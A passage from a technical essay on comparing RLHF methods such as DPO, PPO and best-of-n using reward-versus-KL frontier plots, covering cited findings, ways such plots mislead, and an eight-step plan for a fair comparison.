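Dymetman gives a small example in which the tendency fails. The task is to write three tokens, from a vocabulary of three, so that the first and last match. The trained policy chooses each token from the previous one alone, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first. The base model succeeds about 35% of the time, which puts the closest fully successful policy 1.05 nats away. As $\beta$ fell, the trained policy put almost all its probability on a single sequence, roughly 2.2 nats from the base. Dymetman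 computed the gradients exactly, so sampling noise can't explain the collapse.

Two papers also give evidence on where in a response the divergence occurs. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions trained by RL on checkable answers. On competition mathematics, the next-token distributions had barely changed at more than 98% of positions for one version and 83% for the other, which was trained without a KL penalty. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that RL mainly shifted words that direct the reasoning, such as "But" and "So", while supervised fine-tuning also shifted many words unrelated to the task. The same measurement on DPO and PPO policies with equal rewards would show whether DPO's extra KL is spread across the response or concentrated in a few places.

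### Can KL compare different methods?

Gao and colleagues argue against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized. With the same kind of proxy and gold reward models, PPO needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimize. Best-of-$n$ only selects among the reference's responses, so its KL grows roughly with $\log n$. PPO changes the policy at every step, and without a KL penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

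PPO and best-of-$n$ looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL. PPO started with a larger gap between the two rewards but eventually reached a higher gold reward than best-of-$n$. Their explanation for the mismatch in KL is that some changes to a policy raise its KL without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior considerably.

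Gao and colleagues calculated the KL for best-of-$n$ with the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula is an upper bound and can be far too high. In the 0/1 example with $n = 1{,}000$, it gives 5.9 nats, but the true KL never exceeds 0.69. For long responses that rarely repeat, the formula can be quite accurate. Any error would have made best-of-$n$ look less efficient than it was, so correcting it could only strengthen the finding that PPO used more KL.

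By the same argument, a DPO policy at 64 nats has not necessarily optimized more than a PPO policy at 27. Proxy reward isn't a good common scale for these two methods either. An experimenter can score DPO's responses with PPO's reward model, but offline DPO never trained on those scores, and its implicit reward is different for every policy.

A frontier plot can still help a developer who will accept a KL of at most 10 nats, because it shows which method offers more reward within that limit. For this purpose, it doesn't matter which changes in the policy produced the KL. KL that doesn't increase reward counts against a method, which is appropriate if every nat of distance is undesirable.

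Whether a large KL is undesirable depends on what it indicates. The usual reason for these plots, given by Beirami and colleagues, is that a policy with a small KL largely keeps the reference's capabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues found some support for this. In a small image-classification task, KL on the new task predicted the loss of earlier abilities ($R^2 = 0.96$), and RL and supervised fine-tuning fell on the same curve. The relationship was weaker for language models ($R^2 = 0.71$).

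Those figures are for the forward KL. In the image task, the reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well ($R^2 = 0.93$), but the two KLs can differ much more for a DPO policy, as the three-response example showed. A developer who mainly wants to preserve other abilities should therefore test those abilities directly as well as measuring KL. If distance doesn't matter to the developer, comparing each method's best gold reward is enough.

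### How a frontier plot can mislead

**Unequal sweeps.** Extra checkpoints help a method most when experimenters choose the best one on the same test that they report. Suppose every checkpoint near a certain KL has a true win rate of 50%, measured on 600 independent comparisons, so the standard error is about 2 percentage points. The best of 4 checkpoints will appear to win about 52% of the time on average, and the best of 40 about 54%. A method with 40 checkpoints will therefore appear to lead an equally good method with 4 by more than 2 points on average.

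KL estimates are also noisy. Selecting checkpoints for the frontier favors those whose KL was underestimated, because the error moves them left on the plot. Confidence intervals for reward alone don't show this bias.

A frontier that plots proxy reward against KL can rise while the gold-reward frontier stays the same, as Gao and colleagues found in their runs with a KL penalty.

In their dialogue tests, Chang and colleagues sampled every method at a temperature of 0.01, which nearly always selects the most probable token. That is reasonable for comparing win rates, but a KL measured at temperature 1 would describe a different distribution from the one that produced those win rates. Lowering the temperature creates divergence even in the untrained reference model. If the reference gives its most probable token a probability of 50% at each of 50 positions, always choosing that token produces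 a KL of about 35 nats from the reference at temperature 1.

For their summarization "frontier", Chang and colleagues sort the test results of trained policies into bins by KL and plot the average reward in each bin. The curve shows how reward varies with KL among a policy's outputs, but not what reward the method would reach if a developer trained a policy with it to a smaller or larger KL.

In the 0/1 example with $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy has a reward of 0.88 and a KL of 0.33 nats, which is one point on the frontier. Binning its individual responses by log-ratio instead puts the failures at −1.43 with a reward of 0 and the successes at 0.57 with a reward of 1. For any optimal policy, the binned points for one prompt lie on a straight line with slope $\beta$, whereas the ideal frontier is a curve that flattens as KL rises. A higher binned curve therefore doesn't show that a method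 has a better frontier. Chang and colleagues' averages for whole policies don't have this problem.

### Designing a fair comparison

A comparison of DPO and PPO that avoids these faults could follow this plan:

1. **Start both methods from the same place.** Use one reference model, one set of prompts, one length limit and one set of preference pairs. Let a gold reward model label the pairs with Bradley–Terry noise, so that the labels match the assumption behind both methods, and train PPO's reward model on those pairs only.
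2. **Add two controls.** PPO trained on the gold reward shows how much of PPO's shortfall comes from its reward model. DPO trained on fresh samples, with labels from PPO's reward model, shows how much of DPO's shortfall comes from the fixed dataset.
3. **Give the methods equal tuning.** Fix the number of trials or the computing budget in advance, and report results for both if they lead to different conclusions. On an easy task like sentiment, include PPO targets of 0.5, 1 and 2 nats.
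4. **Save checkpoints by KL.** Use the same KL intervals for both methods, and continue until the gold reward has clearly peaked.
5. **Select and test on different prompts.** Choose settings and checkpoints on validation prompts, then measure the chosen policies once on new ones.
6. **Measure reward and KL on the same responses.** Sample them from the trained policies at temperature 1, and report the uncertainty of both measurements.
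7. **Compare at KL values chosen in advance.** Repeat every setting with several random seeds, and limit the claim to the range of KL that both methods reached. If the curves cross, report where.
8. **Report what the KL axis hides.** Length, diversity among good responses, forward KL and scores on unrelated tasks can all differ between policies at the same point on the plot.

With six settings, three seeds and four methods (including the controls), this takes 72 training runs. That is feasible for a model the size of GPT-2-large but expensive for a large chat model, where experimenters might have to use only two or three KL values.

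A task with a 0/1 reward would make the results easier to interpret. Experimenters can estimate the reference's success rate on each prompt and use Dymetman's formulas to draw the ideal frontier, even at KL values where reweighting samples wouldn't work for a graded reward. They could then see how far each method falls short of the best possible policy, as well as which one is ahead. Prompts on which the reference almost never succeeds would need many samples, because a small error in a very low success rate changes the required KL a lot.
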